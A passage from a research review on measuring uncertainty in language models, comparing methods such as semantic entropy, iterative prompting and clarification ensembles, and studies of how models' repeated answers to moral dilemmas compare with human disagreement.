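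The problem was worse in larger models. As Gemma 3 grew from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, the concordance of semantic entropy rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA*. Tomov and colleagues explain that the smallest model has often learned none of the right answers, so its guesses vary widely. A model that has learned several right answers may also vary its answers, but this variation doesn't reflect a lack of knowledge. On most questions, the instruct models gave the same answer every time, even when several were correct, which left little variation to analyse.

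Entropy can also fail when there is only one right answer. *When an LLM Is Apprehensive about Its Answers* (Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues, 2025) measured how well next-token entropy predicted models' mistakes on about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. For the model Phi-4, the score was 0.73 in biology, 0.55 in mathematics and 0.50, or chance, in law. Entropy predicted mistakes better for the much larger Qwen 72B, with scores of 0.83, 0.73 and 0.69 in the same three subjects. It worked best on questions that needed little reasoning.

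### Are Wikipedia counts a fair standard?

The weakest part of the experiment by Tomov and colleagues is p*. As the *Frozen* example showed, a model can be right every time and still have a large error when measured against Wikipedia counts. Tomov and colleagues repeated the test with counts from two other large bodies of text and got similar scores. When they allowed for uncertainty in the counts, the methods did even worse. The result therefore does not depend on one particular corpus, but these checks do not establish that frequency is the right standard.

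Tomov and colleagues assign a probability of 0.01 to any correct answer that never appears in the samples. On the fire triangle question, a model that always answers "oxygen" therefore has an error of about 2.2, compared with about 3.5 for a model that always gives the wrong answer "carbon". Much of what they count as error is thus a lack of variety. Semantic entropy is zero for the model that always answers "oxygen", which is reasonable if the aim is to catch false answers, but they count it as a failure.

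These methods would therefore probably detect false answers better than the low scores suggest. But even if any correct answer were accepted, entropy could not distinguish an even split between right answers from an even split between wrong ones.

### Testing whether a suggestion changes the answer

Yadkori and colleagues (2024) designed iterative prompting to separate ignorance from a free choice among right answers. They reasoned that a model that knows several French rivers has no cause to change its answer when someone mentions the Rhône, while a model that is guessing a birthday may adopt any date it sees. Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, describe the steps:

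1. Ask the question several times and record the probability of each answer.
2. Add one of those answers to the prompt, ask again, and record the new probabilities. Do this for each answer in turn.
3. Group the answers by meaning and compute the mutual information between the suggested answer and the new one. It is zero if suggestions make no difference, and it grows as they become more influential.

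Suppose a model is split evenly between 3 July and 15 June for the chemist's birthday, and suggesting either date raises that date's probability to 0.9. The mutual information is then about 0.37. If a model is split evenly between the Loire and the Rhône and no suggestion changes that, the mutual information is zero. Semantic entropy is 0.69 in both cases. Iterative prompting can tell the two cases apart because it uses more than the original distribution p, so the proof by Tomov and colleagues does not rule it out.

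In their experiment, however, iterative prompting did no better than semantic entropy. They attribute this to its assumptions about how models react to misleading text in a prompt, which other research has found unrealistic. Sharma and David adapted the method to computer code and tested GPT-3.5 on easy programming problems. The correlation between uncertainty and the share of tests the code passed was −0.22 for iterative prompting and −0.56 for an entropy method. They suspect that their problems were too clearly specified for iterative prompting to have any advantage.

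A high score on assisted death would be hard to interpret. A model that answers yes when the prompt contains "yes" may be morally unsure, or it may just tend to agree with any prompt. A low score would also be ambiguous. If the model has learned a stable mixture of many people's views, a suggested answer would have little effect on its answers, just as when it has learned the names of several rivers.

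### Asking clearer versions of the question

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, change the question instead. Their example is "Who is the president of this country?", which does not identify the country. A language model first writes several clarifications, such as one specifying the United States and another specifying France. The researchers then put each clarified question to the model being tested ten times and pool the answers. The entropy of the pooled answers splits into two parts:

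H(Y) = I(Y ; C) + E[H(Y | C)]

Y is the answer and C is the clarification. I(Y ; C) measures how much the answers differ between clarifications, which Hou and colleagues treat as ambiguity in the question. E[H(Y | C)] is the average spread of answers within each clarified question, which they treat as ignorance. With two countries and one consistent name for each, the total uncertainty is 0.69, all from ambiguity. If the model instead gives two names equally often for each country, the total doubles to 1.39, half from ambiguity and half from ignorance.

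Hou and colleagues tested whether the ambiguity part could identify which of 200 AmbigQA questions human annotators had marked as ambiguous. With GPT-3.5 answering and GPT-4 writing the clarifications, it ranked an ambiguous question above a clear one 72% of the time, compared with 55% for semantic entropy. With AmbigQA's own clarifications the figure rose to 90%, so the main difficulty is noticing what is unclear. Min and colleagues found when they built AmbigQA that some ambiguities become apparent only after reading several Wikipedia pages.

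*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (Walha, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) keeps the clarifications but stops sorting answers into separate groups. Its method, Spectral Uncertainty, converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, measures how similar every pair of answers is, and computes an entropy from the resulting table. Answers such as "extremely high" and "somewhat high" can then count as partly alike. On AmbigQA, the method ranked ambiguous questions above clear ones 69% of the time for Phi-4, compared with 63% for the method of Hou and colleagues, but both scored about 60% for the larger Llama 4 Maverick. The gain was much bigger on AmbigInst, a set of deliberately unclear instructions, where Spectral Uncertainty scored about 86% for both models and the older method 70–72%. Spectral Uncertainty takes a lot of computation, since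 one question can require 100 sampled answers.

Clarification works only if the user left something out. A model that names different French rivers will keep doing so after any sensible clarification, and the formula will count this variation as ignorance. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that their reading of the second part assumes unclear input is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty.

### Reading the reasons behind the answers

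In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, Nan, He and colleagues (2025) have a second model read the sampled answers together with their reasons. When they asked a model who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, some answers named Robert Borden, noting that he served until July, while others named Arthur Meighen, noting that he took office in July. The answers agree on the history but interpret "in 1920" differently. Another question asked which energy changes occur when someone turns on a battery-powered torch. Five answers started with electrical energy and five with chemical energy. The explanations showed that the first five were mistaken about batteries, which store chemical energy.

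The method has three steps:

1. Ask the question ten times and compute the entropy of the answers. Nan and colleagues measure it in bits, so a 5–5 split scores 1, and they keep questions that score above 0.89. With two competing answers, a 6–4 split passes and a 7–3 split does not.
2. Give the question and all ten answers to a second model, usually OpenAI's o1-mini, and say that they came from someone called Tom. The second model chooses one of three labels: the question is unclear ("question ambiguity"), Tom lacks knowledge ("knowledge gaps"), or both. Nan and colleagues invented Tom because earlier work suggested that models judge other people's answers more reliably than their own.
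3. If the label involves missing knowledge, ask the second model to name the missing fact or concept.

Nan and colleagues had no list of correct labels to check against, so they tested the labels indirectly. They had a model clarify each question, sampled ten new answers and measured how far the entropy fell. If the labels were right, clarification should lower the entropy most on questions labelled "question ambiguity". The table shows the average fall in entropy for questions from AmbigQA and from OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions.

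| Model and questions | Question ambiguity | Both | Knowledge gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, AmbigQA | 37.1% | 28.1% | 24.3% |
| GPT-3.5, AmbigQA | 42.1% | 32.3% | 30.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, OpenBookQA | 67.1% | 53.8% | 51.7% |
| GPT-3.5, OpenBookQA | 27.7% | 23.8% | 23.7% |

The order was as predicted in all four cases and stayed the same when Llama 3 8B diagnosed its own answers, but the differences are modest. Clarification also reduced entropy considerably on questions labelled as showing a lack of knowledge, perhaps because the clarifications supplied some of that knowledge. These results are averages over groups of questions, so they are weak evidence that any single label is correct. Nan and colleagues say that the test cannot measure precisely how accurate the labels are.

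This matters in one of their examples, a badly worded science question that asked whether slope measures the difference in elevation between the top and base of a penny, a tower, a pyramid or a box. The model's answers split between the tower and the pyramid, and o1-mini labeled the wording as the cause. But one answer falsely claimed that a pyramid has no continuous incline, so "both" (wording and factual error) would have been a better label.

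To test step 3, Nan and colleagues looked up the missing concept online and added a short explanation to the question. On hard physics questions where GPT-4o had been uncertain, this raised its accuracy from 30% to 72%, but Llama 3 8B improved only from 28% to 35%. They also checked 40 physics and chemistry questions by hand and found that the model still got 23 wrong after receiving the explanation, usually because of faulty logic or calculation. A model can therefore have the relevant knowledge and still give varying answers because it reasons badly, and none of the three labels covers this case.

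### What carries over to moral questions

None of these tests has a label for value disagreement. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty "too crude" for language models, but finer divisions also leave out values. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) separates unclear input, missing knowledge and randomness in choosing tokens. *Why Don't You Know?* separates missing knowledge, unclear input and questions with several valid answers. If o1-mini received ten split answers on assisted death, it would have to attribute the split to an unclear question or gaps in Tom's knowledge, even if the question was clear and Tom knew every relevant fact.

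Clarifying a moral question may remove some of the variation in a model's answers. For example, someone who asks about assisted death may not have said whether a doctor would give the drug or the patient would take it. But if the answers remain evenly split after that is settled, the formula of Hou and colleagues attributes the remaining 0.69 to ignorance, even if the cause is a conflict of values.

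The result changes if the clarifying model also specifies values. It might write one version of the question for a reader who puts autonomy first and another for a reader who puts protecting frail patients first. If the answers were always yes for the first reader and always no for the second, the formula would attribute the whole 0.69 to ambiguity. The same conflict of values can therefore count as ignorance or as ambiguity, depending on what the clarifying model specifies. Specifying a value doesn't settle the conflict, because the user may be asking which value should come first.

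Reading the reasons is the most promising of these approaches for moral questions, because reasons can show what the answers disagree about. Suppose a model answers the question about a city tax on sugary drinks ten times, with five replies in favour and five against. The reasons might follow any of these patterns:

| Replies in favour | Replies against | Likely source of the split |
|---|---|---|
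| Residents will drink much less, and better health justifies the tax. | Better health would justify the tax, but residents will shop in the next town. | Effects |
| Residents will drink less, and better health justifies the tax. | Residents will drink less, but the city should not steer adults' choices. | Liberty |
| Residents will drink much less, and better health justifies the tax. | Residents will shop in the next town, and the city should not steer adults' choices. | Unclear |

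In the top row, all ten replies accept the same standard for judging the tax but disagree about what shoppers will do, so sales figures from cities with such a tax could help settle the disagreement. In the middle row, all ten make the same forecast, so better forecasts would not help. The bottom row may be the most common, because a reply that argues for one side tends to include every point in its favour. The forecasts and the values then change together, so a researcher cannot tell from the reasons alone which matters more and would have to hold one fixed and ask again.

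Replies also leave premises out. A reply that objects to the tax only on grounds of liberty may rest on the premise that the tax would work, or on no forecast at all. The comparison would be fairer if the prompt required every reply to include a forecast and the value given most weight. Putting both before the verdict would also help, because otherwise they may only justify an opening "Yes" or "No" that the model produced by chance.

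*Why They Disagree* (2025) sorted human arguments in a similar way. It analysed three debates about the risks of AI and classified the points of disagreement as factual, causal or evaluative. In all three, the speakers disagreed more about what will happen and how the world works than about values. People often leave their values unstated, so the researchers also reconstructed implicit premises. The study shows that disagreements over values can be labelled, at least in debates between people, but there seems to be no published test that applies such a label to a model's repeated answers.

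Such a test would also have to check the model that does the labelling. Sychev and colleagues asked a large model to rate the difficulty of their exam questions, and its ratings predicted other models' mistakes no better than chance. On a question about a drinks tax, the labelling model could also treat its own position on liberty as a fact and label disagreement with it as ignorance. Researchers could check for this by instructing a model to write ten replies that share one set of values but use different forecasts, and ten that share a forecast but rank the values differently. Since they would know why the replies in each set differ, they could then test whether the labelling model can tell the two sets apart.

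## Repeated moral dilemmas compared with human judgements

If a model's answers vary because moral questions are hard, they should vary most on the dilemmas that divide people. Researchers have tested this by giving models the same dilemmas many times and comparing the results with human answers. Most of the models varied far less than people do, and their confidence was only loosely related to how much people disagreed.

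### Clear and ambiguous scenarios

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) describe MoralChoice, an early large survey of this kind, in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*. They presented 28 models with 687 clear scenarios and 680 ambiguous ones, each with two possible actions. In one clear scenario, a driver can slow down for a pedestrian or accelerate and hit them. In one ambiguous scenario, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die.

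A model's answers often depend on the wording of a question and the order of the options, so the researchers wrote each scenario in six forms, using three phrasings with the actions in both orders. For ambiguous scenarios, they sampled ten answers per form. They then measured the average entropy within a form and how far the answers differed between forms. Together these make up the entropy of the pooled answers. Hou and colleagues divide entropy in a similar way, but use clarifications rather than phrasings.

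A model that always picks the action listed first has zero entropy within each form of the question, but its pooled answers split evenly between the two actions, which gives one bit of entropy. The method attributes that entire bit to the form of the question, so it would not be mistaken for moral doubt.

Most models chose the commonsense action in clear scenarios, and most were uncertain in ambiguous ones. Seven models, including GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, had firm preferences even in the ambiguous scenarios, with an average entropy of about 0.7 bits, which corresponds to an 80/20 split. Four of the seven, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also agreed closely with one another, and all four strongly preferred refusing to help the mother die. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences gave these models leanings that carried over to ambiguous cases. If so, a model's firm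 verdict may reflect how the company trained it more than how hard the question is.

MoralChoice can't show whether the models were uncertain about the same dilemmas as people. The researchers compared the models' answers with a label of the researchers' own, "ambiguous", rather than with the shares of people who chose each action. They also entered a probability of 0.5 whenever a model gave no valid answer to one form of a question, which makes a refusal look like an even split.

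### Who gets the kidney?

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compares models with people directly. Each question describes two patients who need the only available kidney, and gives each patient's age, number of child dependents and daily alcoholic drinks before diagnosis. The 14 questions come from an earlier study of people by McElfresh and colleagues. In nine of them, the patients differ in only one respect. The other five combine several differences, for example by pairing a 32-year-old with two dependents with an 18-year-old with none. Each model answered all 14 questions 60 times at temperature 1.

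Across the 14 choices, 17.3% of human answers went against the majority. The eight models in this comparison went against their own usual choice less often, from 0.2% of answers for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Even Claude 3.5 Haiku answered seven of the 14 questions the same way all 60 times. In each of the other seven, the patients had different numbers of dependents. Its largest split, 65% to 35%, was between two 55-year-olds who drank equally, one with no dependents and one with two.

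The models were also steady where they disagreed with people. In a separate test, Dickerson and colleagues used scenarios that Boerstler and colleagues had designed to divide opinion, along with some in which one patient was better placed in every respect. In the one-sided cases, more than 90% of people typically chose the same patient, and the models agreed with them. In several of the divisive cases, most models preferred the patient whom most people had rejected. For example, people were willing to let child dependents outweigh a patient's record of serious crimes, but the models often refused. Random variation wouldn't produce this pattern, so the models seem to have stable priorities that differ from most people's.

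### Disagreement, indecision and sampling noise

The 17.3% for people and the 0.2–6.2% for models measure different things. The human figure comes from many people who each faced the 14 choices, and it could be just as high if every one of them were certain. The model figures come from asking one system the same question 60 times. A person with a firm view would probably give the same answer all 60 times, but someone who is only 60% sure might do so too, as the example of credences from MacAskill and colleagues showed.

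Experiments on moral dilemmas can confuse three kinds of variation:

| Kind of variation | What happens | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | Different people reach different verdicts. | Put the question to many people. |
| Indecision | One person cannot settle on a verdict. | Offer a way to decline, ask how sure the person is, or ask again on another day. |
| Sampling noise | The software draws different tokens from the same probabilities. | Put an identical question to one model many times. |

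To look for indecision, Dickerson and colleagues repeated the 14 choices with a coin flip as a third option. People used it in most of the scenarios. Models rarely did, and even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which used it most, chose it much less often than people did. The researchers also tried replacing the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information". Models seldom chose any of these, including the last, which would have been a natural way to report a missing fact. They therefore rarely indicated either missing information or a moral tie.

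How much a model's answers vary can be a poor guide to how often it chooses to flip a coin. When two patients differed only in having one dependent or two, Gemini 1.5 Pro split its choices 50–50 at temperature 0 and 40–60 at temperature 2, but it never chose the coin at either temperature when that option was offered. When the researchers put each question in a fresh conversation, the same model always chose the coin in two scenarios where the patients differed only in how much they drank. In the main runs at temperature 1, which had no coin option, it had picked the same patient every time in all the scenarios of that type. Those runs also kept earlier answers in the conversation, so the comparison isn't exact, but counting verdicts alone would have suggested that the model was in doubt about dependents and not about drinking.

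Noise can also look like indecision. At temperature 2, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 almost always chose to flip a coin, but they frequently produced gibberish, and the researchers had to resample until they got a readable decision. The coin flips are therefore weak evidence of moral doubt.

Dickerson and colleagues defend comparing one model with a crowd because a hospital might consult a single model about many patients, so the overall distribution of its answers matters. This is a good reason to worry if the model never expresses a view held by a sixth of people, but a weaker reason to want its recommendations to vary at random, because two identical pairs of patients could then receive opposite recommendations by chance. A model could instead give the same recommendation every time and mention how many people would choose otherwise.

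### What training on human choices repaired

The same researchers tested whether a modest amount of further training (fine-tuning) would make models choose more like people do. Each of 132 people had made 40 kidney choices. The researchers trained four open models on 30 choices from each person, 3,960 in total, and tested them on the remaining ten. The table shows how often each model predicted the person's answer.

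| Model | Two patients only: before | After | With a coin flip: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54% | 69% | 41% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 74% | 46% | 59% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58% | 77% | 45% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56% | 72% | 41% | 56% |

Training also corrected some of the models' priorities. Before training, the models chose the lighter drinker much less often than people did, and afterwards about as often. None of the four models flipped the coin before training, but all of them did in a substantial share of answers afterwards.

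The models had learned that people are sometimes undecided, but not on which questions. More than 60% of the models' coin flips came on questions where the person had made a choice, and the models did not flip in more than 75% of the cases where the person had.

Some of this failure may have been unavoidable. Each person saw a different random set of patients, so every test question had only one person's answer, and the prompt did not identify that person. A question that left one person torn might have been easy for another. A further test gives some support for this. The researchers fitted simple statistical programs to 20 choices from a single person. When the coin was an option, these programs predicted that person's other choices 71–76% of the time, compared with 64–67% for similar programs fitted to everyone's choices together. Fine-tuning on pooled answers erases such differences between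 people, so it is poorly suited to teaching a model about individual indecision.

### Confidence that depends more on the model than on the dilemma

In *Dropouts in Confidence*, Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2026) measured uncertainty without sampling. They used the Moral Machine, an experiment by Awad and colleagues in which people decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The dilemmas vary along nine dimensions, such as more lives against fewer, young against old, people against pets, and swerving against staying on course. Kwon and colleagues generated 1,000 scenarios for each dimension and gave them to 32 open models. They started each reply with "Case" and recorded the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next token.

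The measure of confidence is (2p − 1)², where p is the probability of the preferred case. It is 0 for an even split, 0.64 when p is 0.9, and 1 when the model is certain. Confidence varied more between models than between dimensions. Most Gemma models were confident about nearly everything, while Llama models tended to be less so. People strongly favour saving more lives but are much less certain whether the car should swerve, whereas most models were about equally confident on both.

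The dilemma had a larger effect in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026), which ran each version of its dilemmas 100 times on four models from the period of GPT-4o. The models made the same choice all 100 times in 70% of the versions that set many people against few, but in only 40% of those that set young against old. The models were steadiest on saving more lives, where people also have a strong preference. Consistency also differed a lot between models. GPT-4o made the same choice all 100 times in 64% of all versions, and Mistral Large did so in 33%.

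### What mutual information and added noise show

Kwon and colleagues divide entropy with a formula that looks like the one for separating ignorance from ambiguity:

H(Y) = I(X ; Y) + H(Y | X)

Here, however, X is the scenario and Y is the model's choice. Conditional entropy, H(Y | X), is the model's average uncertainty about its choice given the scenario. Mutual information, I(X ; Y), measures how much the choice depends on the scenario, not the model's ignorance. A model that is certain in every scenario, and picks Case 1 in half of them and Case 2 in the other half, has mutual information of one bit, the maximum, and conditional entropy of zero. A model that gives both cases a probability of 0.5 every time has mutual information of zero and conditional entropy of one bit. High mutual information therefore indicates a decisive model here, whereas in an ensemble it would indicate that the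 models contradict one another.

The researchers then added noise through dropout, randomly switching off 5% or 10% of the connections in each model's attention layers while it computed an answer. They compared each model's average preferences on the nine dimensions with those of the people in the Moral Machine. At 10% dropout, 24 of the 32 models moved closer to the human averages. Llama 3 70B was the closest both without dropout and at 10%, and its distance from those averages fell from 0.69 to 0.52.

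Kwon and colleagues attribute the improvement to reduced overconfidence, but their figures make this doubtful. Total entropy and mutual information rose with dropout, while conditional entropy hardly changed, so on average the models were no less sure about individual dilemmas. Total entropy depends on how evenly a model picks "1" and "2" over all the dilemmas. If the cases came in random order, a rise could mean only that the models had become less biased towards one of the two labels.

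Noise alone can also bring a model closer to human averages. Suppose that people spare the younger person in 75% of choices and a model does so in 100%. If a coin toss replaces 30% of the model's answers, it will spare the younger person 85% of the time, which is closer to the human figure. But the coin toss would replace answers as often in easy dilemmas as in hard ones, and the model itself would be no more uncertain about either. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that dropout worsened the match on some dimensions, including age and species, and that it makes decisions less predictable. They would prefer models to learn moral uncertainty from their training data.

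### Everyday dilemmas and the range of values

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* tested models on 1,618 everyday dilemmas from the forum "Am I the Asshole?", with 51,776 human judgements, or about 32 per dilemma. Because the forum's posts may be in the models' training data, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them and kept only the 7.2% that it never identified as coming from the forum. They also kept only comments that judged the behaviour acceptable or unacceptable and dropped those that asked for more information, so the human data record disagreement but not indecision.

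Ten models judged each dilemma as many times as people had. The researchers then measured the gap between the shares of human and model verdicts that were "acceptable". The average gap was 23 percentage points for the best single model, OpenAI's o1, and 22 for a panel that combined the models. When nearly everyone agreed, the models' shares were close to the human share. On the most divided dilemmas, the gap rose to about 30 points for the panel and 34 for the GPT models, because models tended to repeat one verdict, usually "acceptable". If people are split evenly, a gap of 34 points can mean that a model answers "acceptable" 84% of the time.

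All ten models were closer to the human shares at temperature 1 than at temperature 0, and their average gap fell from 29 points to 22. As with dropout, more randomness made the models' answers look more like a crowd's, but it did not make the models better at representing why people disagree.

The researchers sorted the values that people and models mentioned in their reasons into 60 groups. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for both, but the top ten made up 81.6% of models' mentions and only 35.2% of people's. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of models' mentions, compared with 5.5% of people's. In divided cases, people drew on a wider range of values than models did.

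The proposed remedy, Dynamic Moral Profiling, works through the prompt:

1. Count how often people appeal to each value when they discuss a given topic, such as family or money.
2. For each answer wanted from the model, draw a few values at random according to those counts, and give each a weight.
3. Put this profile in the prompt and ask for a verdict and a reason based on it.

This reduced the average gap from 22 points to 8, and the gap on the most divided dilemmas from 31 to 5. The models' ten most mentioned values fell from 81.6% to 51.3% of mentions. Profiles built from only six broad moral foundations did not help, so the improvement seems to have depended on the detail of the values, not just on varying the prompt.

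One reason for caution is that the researchers built the profiles from the same collection of human comments they used to judge the result. The 5-point gap is also surprisingly small. With 32 answers per dilemma, a model whose probabilities exactly matched an even human split would still miss that split by about 7 points on average because of sampling noise alone.

Even if the numbers are correct, the method simulates disagreement rather than measuring the model's own doubt. The researchers sample a set of values for each answer to follow, so a 50–50 split reflects the mix of values they sampled. This could help someone who wants to see a range of views, but it would not show what the model would conclude if it had to weigh the values itself.

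### Newer models

Most of these results come from models that are now old. The kidney study covered GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini models up to 2.5 Pro. The newest models in the study of everyday dilemmas included o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Kwon and colleagues used open models up to Qwen3 and Gemma 3.

The limited evidence on their successors supports the same conclusion. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) measured how much of a respondent's judgement lies near an even split. The figure was 0.6 for people, but 0.2 or less for the Claude 4.5 and GPT series. The older and smaller Claude 3 Haiku was much closer to people, at 0.5, so newer models are not necessarily better at reflecting human hesitation.

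A high rate of agreement with the majority can hide this problem from a test that scores only verdicts. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict of human annotators in 88–89% of cases, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another. The models agreed among themselves even more often, and they based their verdicts on different moral grounds from those that people gave.

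Some of the variation in a model's verdicts tracks how hard the question is. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* reports that unstable verdicts were concentrated in morally ambiguous cases, and that models giving different verdicts on identical runs of a dilemma were also more likely to change their verdict when its wording changed. Instability is therefore a useful warning that a case is hard, but it does not show what makes the case hard.

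*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) has models including GPT-5.4, Qwen-3.7-Max and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate actions from 1 to 7, which could help to separate indecision from noise. A model that always answers 4 takes a consistent middle position, whereas one that alternates between 1 and 7 has the same average but contradicts itself. A yes-or-no question cannot distinguish the two. None of these experiments includes a model from late 2026, so their figures may not describe the newest systems.

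### Where models disagree with one another

Comparing many models gives different results from comparing many answers from one model. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated text-sorting tasks from 14 political science studies. One task was to decide whether a United Nations speech presents climate change as a threat to security. Three doctoral students and 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, labelled 100 texts per study using the same written rules.

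The researchers measured disagreement among the 13 models as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share that answered yes. The score is 0 if all the models agree, 0.14 if one dissents and 0.26 if two do. The models disagreed more on texts that divided the students than on texts that the students labelled unanimously. In the seven studies where the students agreed more, the models' average score was 0.250 on the divisive texts and 0.075 on the unanimous ones. In the other seven, the averages were 0.239 and 0.085.

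This is consistent with the kidney study, since thirteen models can disagree about a hard text even if each would repeat its own answer 60 times. Nakamura and colleagues report that repeated runs of one model can also indicate ambiguity, though some runs are more informative than others. A panel doesn't fully solve the problem for moral questions either, since the panel in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* still differed from people by about 30 points on the most divided dilemmas. If several models share a leaning, combining their answers will preserve it.

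A model's answers can also vary as much as human judgements do, but on different items. In *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?*, Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues (2026) had six experts and four open models identify the main values expressed in 12 long interviews. They varied the prompts and checked whether each model's answers varied on the same values as the experts' answers. The highest rank correlation was 0.46, for Qwen3 30B, where 1 would be a perfect match. A small DeepSeek model's answers varied almost exactly as much as the experts disagreed, but over different values.

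Nakamura and colleagues also tested why their coders disagreed. For one of the 14 tasks, they wrote clearer definitions and added guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and most of the recent models also agreed more with the students. Much of the disagreement had therefore come from vague instructions. A clearer rule could also produce agreement about who should get a kidney, for example by telling everyone to choose the younger patient regardless of dependents. But it would decide in advance the question people disagree about, which is which consideration matters more.

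## What changes a model's answer, and what its internal states show

Changing the question can reveal more about why a model's answers vary than repeatedly sampling the same question. If the answers differ because the model lacks a fact, supplying that fact should bring them together. Disagreement caused by conflicting values should remain after the facts are supplied, and shrink only when the prompt says which value takes priority. The proof by Tomov and colleagues does not rule out this approach. Clarification ensembles work similarly, but they add whatever the user left out without separating facts from values.

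### A test on the drinks tax

No study seems to have run this test on a model's repeated answers, so this example is a proposal with invented numbers. A researcher asks each of three imaginary models whether a city should tax sugary drinks, using five versions of the question and asking each version 100 times. Three versions tell the model to assume that the tax works, so residents drink far fewer sugary drinks and few of them shop in the next town. A fourth tells it to assume that the tax fails because residents buy the same drinks elsewhere. The table shows how many of the 100 replies favour the tax.

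| Added to the question | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| The tax works. | 95 | 52 | 51 |
| The tax fails. | 4 | 3 | 48 |
| The tax works, and health matters more than free choice. | 97 | 96 | 53 |
| The tax works, and free choice matters more than health. | 6 | 4 | 49 |

When the prompt includes the statement that the tax works, 95 of Model A's replies agree and its semantic entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.20, so its split came mostly from differing forecasts of whether the tax would work. Model B's replies remain split with that statement and converge only when the prompt includes a ranking of health and free choice. Model C's replies split about the same way in every version, which suggests noise, incoherence or a failure to use the prompt.

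A researcher who used only the version in which the tax fails could wrongly conclude that Model B had lacked a fact. Model B's split disappears in that version too, because a tax that does nothing for health gives nobody a reason to restrict free choice, and the conflict of values no longer arises. The supplied facts must therefore leave some reason to support each side.

Ranking the values in the prompt gives weaker evidence than supplying the facts, because any model that follows instructions, including Model A, will change its verdict when told what to value. Model B differs from Model A in that its answers stay split even after the prompt supplies the facts. But the test cannot distinguish moral uncertainty from value disagreement, because a model with no settled way to weigh health against liberty would produce the same results as one that imitates two camps of people.

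Real results would be less clear. If a model went from 50 replies in favour out of 100 to 70 after being given the facts, the original split probably came from both factual uncertainty and moral disagreement, yet the entropy would fall only from 0.69 to 0.61. Researchers should therefore report the counts as well as the entropy. They also need enough replies to distinguish a real change from chance. With 100 replies, a share near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so Model B's move from 50 to 52 could easily be chance. With ten replies, the standard error is about 16 points.

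### How much answers change without new facts

A model's answer may change only because the prompt is worded differently. Researchers need to know how often this happens before they attribute a change to the facts they added.

An early large study of the problem came from Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* They used GPT-4 to write about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, counting translations, and measured four kinds of consistency:

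- between paraphrases of the same question
- between related questions on one topic, such as whether euthanasia is morally acceptable and whether it should be legal
- between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of a question
- between English, Chinese, German and Japanese versions.

The large models were fairly consistent, but less so on controversial topics than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving. On a scale where 0 means no variation and about 0.46 means switching completely between two options, Llama 3 scored about 0.4 across related questions on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights. Its base version scored about 0.2 and 0.1, respectively. Training after pretraining therefore seems to have made the model's consistency depend more on the topic. Across controversial American topics, Llama 3 was more consistent than the people who took part, with an average of 0.19 compared with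 their 0.29.

Some of this variation may be reasonable, since someone can think euthanasia is wrong without wanting the law to forbid it. Moore and colleagues did not vary the facts, so their results cannot show whether the models' answers varied more on the effects of legal euthanasia or on its morality. The models they tested, such as Llama 3 and GPT-4o, are also old now.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* also measured how often each kind of change flipped four models' verdicts on "Am I the Asshole?" stories (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5 72B). Some changes altered the story, while others altered only the instructions or the form of the answer.

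| Change | Example | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Three runs of the same prompt | 8.3% |
| Surface edit | Mentioning that the weather was warm | 7.5% |
| Persuasion cue | Adding that most people think the narrator overreacted | 10.8% |
| Point of view | Retelling the story in the third person | 24.3% |
| Order of the answer | Asking for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
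| Place of the instructions | Moving them to the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions | 22.5% |
| Free-form answer | Giving the story with no instructions | 55.0% |

Surface edits changed no more verdicts than rerunning the same prompt. Retelling the story from another point of view changed far more, although two reviewers checked 100 of the altered stories and agreed that all of them kept the original moral conflict. The figure for free-form answers is the least certain, because another model had to infer the verdicts, and two people who classified a sample of these answers agreed on only 66% of them.

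Small changes in wording could also work against their apparent purpose. In one story, the narrator questions a girlfriend's decision to drink tea because caffeine makes her anxious. When the researchers replaced the closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming the narrator.

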